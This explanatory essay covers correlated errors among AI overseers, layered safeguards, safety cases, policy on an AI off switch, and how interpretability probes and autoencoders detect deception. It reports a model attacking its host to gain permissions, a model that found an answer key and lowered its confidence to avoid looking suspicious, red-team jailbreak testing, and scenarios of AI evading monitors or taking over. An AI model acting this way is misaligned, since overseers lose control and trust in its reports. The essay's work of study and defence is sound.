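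In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how often two language models accept the same false statement. They gave 15 openly available models claims from five datasets and read each model's verdict both from its answer and from a probe on its activations. Pairs of models jointly accepted 13.3 per cent of the false claims in their answers and 9.1 per cent according to the probes. The correlation between errors was about the same, at 0.25 for answers and 0.28 for probes. The probes reduced joint acceptance because each was more accurate than the model's answers, but their errors were no more independent. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation but barely changed how many false claims both models accepted.

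Gorbett and colleagues' result is less damaging to the portfolio argument than it looks, because they compared probes with other probes, and Nanda wants to combine a probe with a black-box check. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested that combination at Anthropic in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, using about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract dangerous weapons information from a model. A probe on the model's internals agreed less with a classifier that read the text than two text classifiers agreed with each other. The probe and classifier together also let fewer attacks through than either did alone. The team chose the weights for combining them using the same data it used to score them, which would inflate the result, but equal weights did nearly as well.

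Anthropic then built a full system along these lines, and testers spent an estimated 1,700 hours attacking it. They found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts, roughly a quarter of the rate for an older system without a probe. This is the best evidence so far that adding an internal signal to an external one can improve a safeguard. But the test only covered people misusing the model, and a model that hides its own goals could behave quite differently.

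Other measurements show how little extra protection similar overseers can provide. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine language models from seven families to judge the logical relation between 1,000 pairs of sentences, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ), where *k* is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. It gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. At that correlation, no number of additional judges could raise the total above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

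Safeguards' failures overlap partly because some cases are hard for any method. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, found that seven safeguards around a small open model did not fail independently, but that most of the association came from differences in case difficulty. They also point out that correlation reduces the benefit of a second safeguard, but the second still helps if it blocks anything the first lets through.

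*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable, a trend more worrying than any single figure. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) agrees and finds even more overlap between models from the same developer. A company that uses its own AI to write, review and test software may therefore overlook the same flaw at every stage, a danger that *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes. If developers hand more of the oversight to AI as their models improve, the shared cause in the first formula will probably grow while they rely more on it staying small. None of these experiments tested the case that matters most, a model trying to evade its overseers, and the correlations there may well be higher than those measured.

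### Making the argument explicit

Other dangerous industries expect a company to make a safety case, not just count its safeguards. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and a safety case should accompany a system from the start of its development until its retirement. An AI safety case that multiplied miss rates together would have to include evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

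*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's safety case for Claude Opus 4, which it presents as the first from a frontier laboratory to address misalignment. The work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and led to a 60-page report on nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Bowman found that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, which weakens the simplest argument for safety, that a model is not capable enough to do damage. The usual division of the argument into capability, alignment and control also proved inadequate.

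*Putting up Bumpers* concedes that its plan could support only a weak safety case, because the plan relies on trial and error and largely gives up on principled arguments that would justify high confidence. The essay proposes testing for shared weaknesses by having a team with full knowledge of the safeguards build a deliberately misaligned model and try to get it past all of them. If the team succeeds, the developer has found a weakness, but the developer learns less if the team fails, because it can try only a few of the many ways a model could be misaligned.

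### Repeated exposure

Developers keep building new systems, so even a small risk accumulates. If the chance of catastrophe in each period is *p*, and one period does not affect the next, the chance of at least one catastrophe in *n* periods is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Over 20 periods, cutting *p* from 2 to 1 per cent lowers the total risk from about 33 to about 18 per cent, so a modest reduction in each period's risk prevents a large share of the expected harm. Over 100 periods the totals are 87 and 63 per cent, and if the exposure never ends, both approach 100 per cent. In that case, halving a constant risk only doubles the average wait for a catastrophe, from 50 periods to 100. The delay is valuable if people use it to lower *p* further or to end the exposure.

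The same formula shows a weakness in Anthropic's plan. Each time developers retrain a model that has set off an alarm, they give a misaligned model another chance to pass the checks. If every attempt were misaligned and had a 5 per cent chance of passing them all, the chance of at least one passing in ten attempts would be about 40 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges this selection pressure. According to the essay, developers with a full set of excellent safeguards could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without much harm, but with only two or three safeguards, and bad luck, a handful of repetitions could end in failure.

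### Systems that come before superintelligence

Nanda thinks interpretability would deserve investment even if it did nothing to make a superintelligence safer. He expects earlier systems, which could transform the world, to be far easier to evaluate and control. They might still be very dangerous if nobody checked them, and extremely useful if people kept them under control.

*Putting up Bumpers* argues that a system of about human-expert ability would struggle to hide harmful intentions. It would have to keep them out of its readable internal features and its written reasoning while testers manipulated its inputs and internal states. It would also have to tell real opportunities to misbehave from staged ones while people routinely spot-checked its work. Developers hope that systems at this level will do much of the later research on alignment. A misaligned one could sabotage that research,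 so catching it early would also protect later systems. Yudkowsky and Soares, however, would not trust any AI to solve alignment on its own.

The early benefit does not depend on settling that dispute. Suppose that ten periods with pre-superintelligent systems each carry a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and that a superintelligence then arrives with a 50 per cent risk that no safeguard can change. The total risk is about 59 per cent. If safeguards halve the risk in each of the ten early periods, the total falls to about 55 per cent, though most of the danger remains.

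### Where the two camps part

Advocates of a halt believe that *c* in the first formula is close to 1 for a superintelligence, because a system that can outthink every overseer is itself a shared cause of failure across the layers. The bottom row of the table shows how little two extra layers help in that case. A commenter on *Plans to build AGI with nuclear reactor-like safety lack* objects to borrowing methods from engineering for the same reason. An intelligent adversary can make normally unrelated failures happen at the same time, so the commenter sees no point in studying correlations measured without one. Such measurements would indeed underestimate the correlation when there is an adversary. The objection is less persuasive for systems that are clever enough to look for weaknesses but not clever enough to find one in every layer at once.

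Defenders of layered safeguards expect to spend a long time with such systems. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* predicts that human-level AI will not arrive at a single moment. In episode *45* of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2025), Samuel Albanie discussed "approximate continuity" as part of the Google DeepMind plan for safe AI that he co-wrote. If ability grows gradually, *c* starts low and rises, and developers can see which layers are weakening and replace them.

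*Contra Collier on IABIED* traces the disagreement to Collier's claim, in a critical review of the book, that continuous progress gives people "more than one shot at the goal". It replies that a weaker AI's failed takeover attempt may provide useful information, but the first misaligned system able to succeed would still be fatal. The information also may not carry over to that system, because an AI that is safe to test sees no realistic option of killing everyone, according to *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*. An AI's behaviour could therefore change abruptly even if its abilities grow gradually. Honeypots address part of this problem by staging a fake opportunity to take over, but only if the model believes the opportunity is real.

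The two camps are closer than they first appear, because both expect today's kinds of safeguards to fail once AI becomes capable enough. Anthropic's plan depends on two key assumptions, that developers can detect misalignment and that existing methods can correct it. According to the essay, both will probably start to fail once systems are substantially superhuman at reasoning, when a model might find ways around the safeguards that no human tester had imagined. Anthropic hopes that tests and warning signs from earlier models will show when that point is near, and that automated researchers will have found better methods by then. Advocates of a halt doubt both, and if they are right, the plan works only if developers stop when they reach that point.

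Someone unsure which of the two views is right still has reason to want layered safeguards. If they give an 80 per cent chance to a world in which the shared cause defeats the safeguards 99 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent chance to one in which it does so 5 per cent of the time, moving from one safeguard to three lowers the overall miss rate from 82.2 to 80.2 per cent. Nearly all of that gain comes from the more hopeful world. In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, the philosopher William MacAskill defended a "kitchen sink" approach of trying many measures at once. When accused of putting all of humanity's eggs in one basket, he answered that the description fits the book's position better than his own. However, layered safeguards and a halt can be pursued together, unless the safeguards make a halt less likely.

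## Whether partial measures help or hinder a later halt

A partial safeguard can leave the world worse off than none. Developers may release a dangerous model because it passed a test, and research into how models work may help them build stronger ones. A modest law may use up the political will for a strict one. Yet some of the firmest advocates of a halt want governments to adopt certain partial measures now, because a later halt would depend on them.

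### When a passed test does harm

False assurance arises when a flawed test finds nothing wrong and somebody who was undecided about a model then releases it. Suppose that a model is dangerous. Let *a* be the chance that its developer releases it without any test, *b* the chance of release after a pass and *m* the chance that the test misses the danger. If a failed test always stops the release, testing increases the risk when

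*m* × *b* > *a*.

A cautious developer might release a possibly dangerous model 20 per cent of the time without a test and every time after a pass. Testing then increases the risk if the test misses more than 20 per cent of dangerous models. If a developer would release the model regardless, no test can increase the risk. False assurance therefore does the most damage among careful people, so this objection to testing is hard to reconcile with the belief that competition makes developers ignore every warning. The objection applies better to governments that might otherwise have intervened.

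Nate Soares argues that without a mature science of AI, officials cannot tell a real solution from a fake one, while the people who want to press ahead have money and status. In his account, one company tells officials how rarely its model says anything offensive, another reports that its model cannot yet deceive people, and a third plans to have AI systems inform on each other.

Interpretability researchers share some of this concern. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability for AI safety, lists false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the field's risks. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to a different kind of reassurance, Dario Amodei's comparison of bank supervision to outside monitoring of Anthropic by METR, an independent evaluator. Karpf replies that bank regulators have an effect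 only because the government can impose serious penalties.

Andreessen Horowitz falsely claimed that AI's hidden reasoning was no longer a problem, which shows that people do use interpretability to reassure governments. There is much less evidence that such reassurance has changed a decision. Developers could avoid most of the danger by letting a bad interpretability result stop a release without treating a good result as permission. That rule is hard to keep under commercial pressure because a company that wants to sell a model has to declare it safe on some basis.

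### Research that makes models stronger

Soares also makes the best-known argument that safety research speeds up AI. He expects that a detailed view of how a language model works would reveal a mess of coincidences and improvised tricks. Researchers would have to untangle it before they could direct the system toward chosen goals, which would also remove errors and inefficiencies. He guesses that the first big gains in capability would come before those in alignment, so safety research would always be catching up. Soares still supports interpretability research, but he thinks a science of AI can help only if something stops people from using it to cause a catastrophe first.

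*Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* likewise warns that successful safety uses of interpretability could also help improve capabilities. For years this worry was mostly theoretical, but there are now some documented cases of it happening.

In December 2022, researchers proposed H3, a new design for language models. Standard models use a mechanism called attention, which compares each word with the earlier ones, so the computation grows with the square of the text's length. H3 used a method whose computation grows more slowly. To work out what the method needed to do, H3's designers drew on Anthropic's analysis of induction heads, small mechanisms inside a model that find an earlier occurrence of a pattern and continue it in the same way. The designers of Hyena, a later model, credited the same line of research. Both groups might have arrived at their designs without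 it, so we know that the research inspired them but not how much time it saved.

The interpretability company Goodfire supplied a more direct example. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, set out to reduce hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. They proceeded as follows:

1. A large model with web search checked the factual claims in answers from a smaller one, Google's Gemma-3-12B. This grading was accurate but expensive.
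2. The team trained probes to predict the grader's verdicts from the smaller model's activations.
3. When a probe flagged a claim, the smaller model had to decide whether to keep, withdraw or correct it.
4. Further probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning made the high-scoring ones more likely.

The resulting system hallucinated 58 per cent less often than the original model when it could choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Scoring a correction with probes cost about a ninetieth as much as using the grader. Of the 58 percentage points, only 10 came from the model itself making fewer false claims, while 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it and 13 from the corrections themselves. Performance on standard tests stayed about the same, so the model became more reliable without becoming more capable in general. The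 lower cost matters more for the capability objection, because probes may offer a cheap training signal for tasks whose answers, unlike those in mathematics, a computer cannot check.

*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports initial success in using models' internals to design rewards for reinforcement learning. According to *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers increasingly use what they learn about models' internals to edit and steer them. The same survey notes that models built to be transparent typically do worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks, so making a model easier to understand does not always make it more capable.

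These cases show that the spillover is real, but none suggests that interpretability drives a large share of AI progress. Its defenders can also point out that developers already have many ways to make models stronger, so one more adds little, whereas one more way to make them safe could help a great deal because so few exist. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* favours publication as long as the work does not advance capabilities more than alignment, though it notes that this is often hard to predict. Researchers can make their work more likely to meet this condition by asking narrow questions, such as how a model represents its goals, and by holding back findings about how to make an architecture more efficient.

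### Modest rules in place of strict ones

Partial measures can displace work towards a halt, as well as laws that would impose one. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) treat alignment and slowing AI down as competitors for the same money and labour, and do not find the choice between them obvious. In *robo's Shortform* (2024), robo, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, complained that people who feared dangerous AI had responded for a decade by researching how to build AI, and that the public's openness to regulation had caught them unprepared. robo predicted a moment when 40 per cent of people would realise that AI could take over, and found almost no plans for what governments should do then.

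The worry with weak laws is that they let politicians say they have dealt with the problem. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue that the US government creates a related problem when it stretches laws written for other industries to cover AI. They compare this to programmers who take shortcuts to meet a deadline and find each later change harder, until they have to stop and rebuild. They want Congress to create a new expert agency, not to halt development, but stopgaps could delay either.

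Recent American experience offers some evidence against the idea that weak rules crowd out strong ones. For years Congress passed no general law on frontier models, but the delay did not build political will for a better one. The government instead ended up with what its former adviser Dean Ball called "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports. Transformer adds that nothing moves Congress like a crisis. If so, political will comes in bursts, and the plans and institutions in place when a burst arrives matter more than how much political will earlier laws used up. A single episode cannot rule out that weak rules displace strong ones, and a law that companies can satisfy by publishing a document may still reduce the pressure for stronger rules. But a register of AI chips would be much more useful to a government that wanted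 to go further than a company's promise to test its own models.

### Preparing an off switch

MIRI's case for an off switch rests on the difference between being able to halt AI development and halting it. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament that building an off switch "doesn't mean it would shut down all AI development", according to openparliament.ca. The aim is to be able to make, verify and enforce an agreement to stop. Bourgon said the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

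Support for the idea extends beyond MIRI. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, calls it "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He argues that anyone who opposes all restraint, yet admits that humanity might need it to survive, is in effect saying that in those cases "our plan is to die". He wants governments to have the option in case stronger evidence of danger appears. Tests, interpretability and reporting duties could help a halt directly by supplying that evidence. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, and LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* explains that one purpose is to reduce the companies' information advantage.

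### How governments could lose the option

Peter Barnett, a MIRI researcher who co-wrote its four scenarios, asks in *The Closing Window* (2026) whether governments that one day want to restrain AI will still be able to. In the halt he describes, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation and enforce the ban with the hardware tracking and monitored sites of an off switch. They would also restrict research that lets people do more with less computation, but people could keep using existing models. Barnett focuses on training because it is harder to hide than running a model. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, but only a few to run.

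He identifies 15 developments that could make such a halt harder or impossible and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. The table lists the main ones.

| Development | Why a halt becomes harder | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips spread to owners whom governments cannot trace | Enough hidden chips could support a secret training run | Difficult |
| More countries learn to make advanced chips | Governments have more factories to watch | Difficult |
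| Developers learn to split training across small clusters | Each cluster can stay below the size that triggers monitoring | Difficult |
| Algorithms become more efficient | A dangerous model needs fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Nobody can prove that every copy is gone | Almost impossible |
| Someone publishes or steals such a model | People can run it on clusters too small to monitor | Almost impossible |
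| Society comes to depend on AI | Restraint costs more and voters may oppose it | Difficult |
| AI companies gain political influence | They can lobby against restraint | Reversible |

Hardware is the most manageable of these problems for now. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres, and a handful of factories make nearly all the best chips. But smuggled chips leave no formal records, and the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly.

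Better algorithms are much harder to contain. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. If a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today, ten chips could do the same job in a little over eight years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster rate. Capability spillover from interpretability matters most for a halt when it improves algorithms, because a discovery that saves computation, as H3 was meant to, brings forward the date when ten chips are enough.

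Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could do the harm itself, if it could substantially help to build such a model, or if people could modify it to do either. A system that automates AI research would therefore qualify even if it could not hurt anyone directly. Deleting such a model does not restore the earlier situation, because rival states could not be sure that every copy was gone. Ordinary training leaves many copies of the weights on many chips, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte.

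Nobody knows where the point of no return lies for any of this, and Barnett concludes that governments should act early. He recommends that they:

- trace existing chips, fight smuggling and fit new chips with location trackers that owners cannot turn off
- steer small customers towards renting chips through the cloud
- use export controls to keep chip production concentrated
- fund technology that can distinguish training a model from running one
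- make companies report capabilities, incidents and chip stockpiles, and protect whistleblowers
- consider resident inspectors, as at American nuclear plants
- begin exchanging information with rival powers, above all between the United States and China.

Barnett advocates a halt and supports these partial measures as preparation for one, stressing that they "do not constitute a halt". He describes their present costs as relatively small but gives no figure, and small firms that could no longer buy chips directly might disagree. None of the measures slows algorithmic progress, which he considers almost impossible to reverse, so an off switch would become somewhat less effective each year that governments waited to use it.

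### Too little regulation or too much

Governments that act early on AI will make mistakes, but Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people worry too much about over-regulation. Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues that its stakes are "minuscule" beside those of under-regulation. Badly designed rules will often just slow AI down, which she considers the same minor harm. She also thinks that a world that stopped AI development would be unlikely to leave it stopped for an extremely long time, and that fear of this is a poor reason to refuse to stop when the danger is urgent.

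In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026) directly challenges the second point, arguing that heavy investment sustains the current pace and that a pause would probably scare investors away and make the process hard to restart. In this view, never building superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. The forecast about investors is plausible in the short run. But it is harder to believe that no later generation would return to a technology this valuable, and Grace's argument requires only that one eventually would.

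In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), an engineer who writes as prof serious warns that rules based on speculative harms can entrench false assumptions, protect established companies and obstruct the experiments that would reveal the real risks. The essay recommends that governments instead invest in detecting harm and intervening quickly. That approach works for harms that leave time to intervene, but the catastrophes that concern Grace may not leave enough time.

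Carlsmith's list of ways restraint can backfire is the best objection, because he shares much of Grace's concern and wants governments to be able to halt AI development. An international regime could concentrate power over AI in very few hands. Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states, and clumsy rules could provoke a backlash without making anyone safer. Progress might also build up during a pause and then reach an unprepared society all at once. These outcomes differ from accidental slowing, and some of them raise the risk of catastrophe itself, so they should not be counted among the minor drawbacks.

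Whether the objection defeats Grace's argument depends on how much damage bad rules could do. Suppose that strict rules cut the risk of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent if designed well and raise it to 12 per cent if designed badly. Strict rules then reduce the expected risk if the chance of bad design is below about 71 per cent. If bad rules raised the risk to 30 per cent instead, a 20 per cent chance of bad design would cancel the benefit. Grace's case for haste is therefore strongest for measures such as chip tracking and incident reports, which would do limited damage if mistaken, and weakest for measures that place all advanced AI under a single authority.

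## What interpretability methods read and why a clean result proves little

The assurance a passed test gives depends on what the test measures and how often it misses problems. Interpretability methods start from activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes an input. In each layer of a language model, every token (a word or part of a word) has its own list of activations, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers can record these lists exactly, but they then have to work out what the numbers mean. The table lists the main methods for doing so.

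| Method | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Activations, and examples with and without a chosen concept | A score for that concept |
| Sparse autoencoder | A huge number of recorded activations, without labels | A long list of features, few of them active at once |
| Circuit tracing | One prompt and a set of features | A diagram of which features triggered which |
| Steering | A direction to add to the activations, and a strength | A change in the model's behaviour |
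| Description in words | Activations | A sentence or a list of words |

### Looking for known and unknown concepts

A linear probe detects one concept that a researcher has chosen beforehand. To build a probe for cats, the researcher runs texts with and without cats through the model, records the activations and fits the formula

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*).

*h* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights of the same length. The expression *w* · *h* multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The number *b* shifts the threshold, and the function σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the total into *p*, a value between 0 and 1 that is the estimated probability that the concept is present. Fitting the probe means finding the *w* and *b* that give a high *p* for the cat texts and a low *p* for the others.

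A 2026 guide to these methods on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a model with only three neurons, whose activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) when the text is about cats. A probe pointing in that direction might have weights of (8, 0, 3.5) and a *b* of −4. If a new text produces activations of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4), the total is 5.6 + 0 + 1.4 − 4 = 3, and *p* is about 0.95. Activations of (0.1, 0.9, 0.2) give a total of −2.5 and a *p* of about 0.08.

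A probe's accuracy depends on the examples used to train it. If they all concern cats as pets, the probe may miss cats in a biology paper or a metaphor. This weakness matters far more in a probe for lying, because nobody can collect examples of every way a model might lie. Developers also can't reliably remove a concept by training the model until the probe stops detecting it. If the concept helps the model score well, training tends to move it to another direction that the probe does not cover.

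Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to find a network's concepts without naming them first. They needed such a tool because most individual neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. They explained this by superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. For example, neurons 1 and 2 together might represent a cat, neurons 1 and 3 a chair, and neurons 2 and 3 bread.

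The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list, made up mostly of zeros, and then tries to recover the original:

*f* = max(0, *E h* + *a*)

*ĥ* = *D f* + *c*

The table of weights *E* and the offsets *a* turn the activations *h* into a list of features, *f*, and the max function replaces negative values with zero. A second table, *D*, and offsets *c* turn the features back into a reconstruction, *ĥ*. Training adjusts all four to make this total as small as possible:

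‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₙ).

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activations and the rebuilt ones. The second penalises active features, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses. A higher λ leaves fewer features active, which makes the result easier to read but the reconstruction less accurate.

People, or more often another AI, then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. Amodei mentions one for "genres of music that express discontent". Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that guess, the features covered at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts. According to Astral Codex Ten, different teams extracted different features from the same model,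 and the names can mislead, because a feature that researchers had labelled "God" could respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

### Tracing steps, changing them and putting them into words

Probes and autoencoders show which concepts are present, but not how the model uses them. Circuit tracing tries to recover the steps between a prompt and an answer, such as the route from Dallas through Texas to Austin. Anthropic's version works roughly as follows:

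1. Researchers train a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts what part of the network will output from what goes into it, using only a few features at a time.
2. They run a single prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributed to each later one.
3. They discard the weakest links until the diagram is small enough to read.
4. They change a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the diagram predicts.

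Anthropic used this method to find that a model plans its rhymes in advance when writing poetry. But each diagram covers only one prompt, and it describes the transcoder's steps, which may differ from the model's own. A July 2025 study listed in *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of interpretability papers, examines how transcoders can be unfaithful in this way.

The fourth step is a form of steering. A researcher adds α*v* to the model's activations *h*, where *v* is a direction associated with some concept and α sets the strength. The researcher can obtain a direction from just two prompts that differ only in the concept, by subtracting the activations for one from those for the other. Anthropic once amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude, which then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Steering is a useful test because it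 can show that a direction affects behaviour, while a probe shows only that the two are correlated.

The effect of changing a feature can still surprise researchers. Anthropic studied why Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking skills, sometimes attacked the computer it was running on to gain more permissions. Using a sparse autoencoder, Anthropic found that features for security risks and unsafe code were active during these attacks. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model became more aggressive when Anthropic blocked those features. It had apparently been using them to recognise that an action was risky and hold back. The labels were accurate, but someone who took them as signs of bad intent and blocked the features would have made the model less safe.

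The newest tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation verbaliser is a second language model that takes activations as input and learns to describe correctly what the first model is processing. A natural language autoencoder adds a check by having another model rebuild the activations from the description alone. In one test, Mythos came across the answer key to its task. The verbaliser's description of Mythos's activations included the idea that too much confidence would "look suspicious", and Mythos then gave the correct answer with low confidence.

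Like other language models, verbalisers give answers even when they lack the information to support them, may fail on kinds of misbehaviour absent from their training, and reach their descriptions in ways nobody can fully explain. They also work most easily as copies of the model they describe, which is a drawback if that model may be untrustworthy.

The Jacobian lens translates a model's activations into words without using a second model to interpret them. Researchers calculate how a tiny change in each activation would alter the model's tendency to produce a particular word, and average the result over about a thousand prompts. When Claude was asked for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, the lens showed "France", although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When researchers substituted "China" for "France", Claude gave China's currency. However,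 the lens picks up what a model is disposed to say, and much of the model's processing may never take that form.

### Amodei's target and Nanda's doubts

Amodei's April 2025 essay proposed combining such tools into a reliable "MRI for AI". He argued that a model's outward behaviour is poor evidence of whether it is deceptive, just as asking people whether they are terrorists is a poor way to find terrorists. Developers could also scan a model, train it further to fix a problem, and scan it again to check that the fix had worked, as doctors do when treating patients. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a shorter timeline than the five to ten years Amodei allowed for diagnosing even very advanced AI.

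He chose an early date because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also supported export controls on chips, partly because a lead of a year or two over China might give interpretability time to mature. His main evidence for optimism was the pace of the work. He wrote that a year earlier, nobody could trace a network's reasoning or identify millions of concepts inside it. That progress is real, but a scan's reliability would depend on how much remains undiscovered, which a count of discoveries doesn't measure.

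Neel Nanda used to believe that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but by May 2025 he thought its problems were as deep as those of judging a model by its behaviour. One problem is reconstruction error. A sparse autoencoder never rebuilds a model's activations perfectly, so its features miss some of the computation, and nobody can be sure that the missing part is harmless. Nanda also describes models as having some clean structure and a long, messy tail of special cases and half-learned habits. He guesses that an important ability such as deception would be in the clean part, but he is not certain.

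Interpretability methods are also harder to apply to large models. Most of the best results came from toy models or older language models. Nanda thinks researchers can apply the methods to larger systems, but probably only with a lot of help from AI, which would introduce its own errors. A capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the available tools cannot read.

Researchers also lack a ground truth to check their explanations against. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard statistical methods found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis ran many comparisons without correcting for chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) collects similar results for AI. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even some causal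 analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, stating its uncertainty and testing it against explicit alternatives. One obvious test is to apply the same method to a random network. If the method explains that network about as well as the trained one, its explanation of the trained network is worth little. They also point to a deeper problem, called identifiability: several explanations may fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind would not help researchers choose between them.

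Nanda is most doubtful that interpretability can prove something is absent from a model. A researcher who finds a mechanism for deception can test it by steering the model, but one who finds nothing has to show that nothing was missed. It is unclear whether that would require understanding 90, 99 or 99.99 per cent of the model. He is therefore more hopeful about using interpretability to expose a misaligned model than to confirm that a model is aligned. A large caveat to his forecast is that he cannot predict what huge numbers of AI researchers working on interpretability might achieve.

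### What a clean reading is worth

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is deceptive. The developer's detector flags 80 per cent of deceptive models (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones.

Imagine 1,000 models in this position, of which 200 are deceptive and 800 honest. The detector flags 160 of the deceptive models and misses 40. It also flags 40 honest models and passes the other 760. Of the 800 models with a clean reading, 40 are deceptive, which is 5 per cent. In general, if *q* is the initial probability of deception, *s* the sensitivity and *a* the false alarm rate, the probability that a model with a clean reading is deceptive is

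*q*(1 − *s*) / [*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *a*)].

If the sensitivity is only 30 per cent, the detector misses 140 of the 200 deceptive models. About 16 per cent of the 900 clean readings then belong to deceptive models, not much below the 20 per cent the developer started with. The table keeps the other assumptions fixed.

| Sensitivity | Chance of deception after a clean reading | Chance of deception after an alarm |
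|---|---|---|
| 99.6% | 0.1% | 83% |
| 80% | 5% | 80% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 5% | 20% | 20% |

When the detector's sensitivity falls from 80 to 30 per cent, the chance that a model with a clean reading is deceptive roughly triples, but an alarm is still a serious warning. A weak detector can therefore be worth running for its alarms. At 5 per cent sensitivity, the detector flags deceptive and honest models equally often, so its results give no information.

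The developer does not know the method's sensitivity on the model it is testing, because it can measure sensitivity only on planted faults. A model that became deceptive by accident may represent its deception differently. The measured sensitivity could be 80 per cent and the real one 30, and the developer could not tell from a clean result.

The top row shows that the detector can miss only about four deceptive models in a thousand if it is to bring the remaining chance of deception down to 0.1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that it meets this standard, a developer would have to test it on nearly 800 deceptive models without missing any. Those models would also have to resemble the ones that training produces naturally, and nobody yet knows how to make hundreds of realistic examples.

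### Two laboratories narrow their aims

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that the field had produced little of practical use and that using it to audit models for deception was out of reach. The next results seemed to contradict him. Later that year Anthropic extracted readable features from a tiny language model, and by May 2024 it had done so for Claude 3 Sonnet. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, hoping they would turn any activation into something people could read.

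The team now thinks it measured its progress badly. It concentrated on reducing reconstruction error without knowing how low the error had to be for the tool to be useful. It learned more from practical tasks. Probes built on a sparse autoencoder's features mostly held up no better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar kinds of text, though the team had expected them to. Sparse autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a model. They remained good at finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that distinguish people and places a model knows facts about from those it does not. The team cut back its work on them in 2025.

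In December 2025 the team announced a wider change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Instead of reverse-engineering whole networks, it would choose problems that matter for safety, try the simplest method first and judge success by a measurable task. It gave several reasons:

- Ambitious work had made disappointing progress, and the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders showed no sign of going away.
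- Most existing methods struggled with large models that act over many steps and write long chains of thought.
- Networks repair themselves, so when researchers disable one part, other parts compensate and hide what it did.
- Newer models showed behaviour worth studying directly, including scheming and awareness of being tested.
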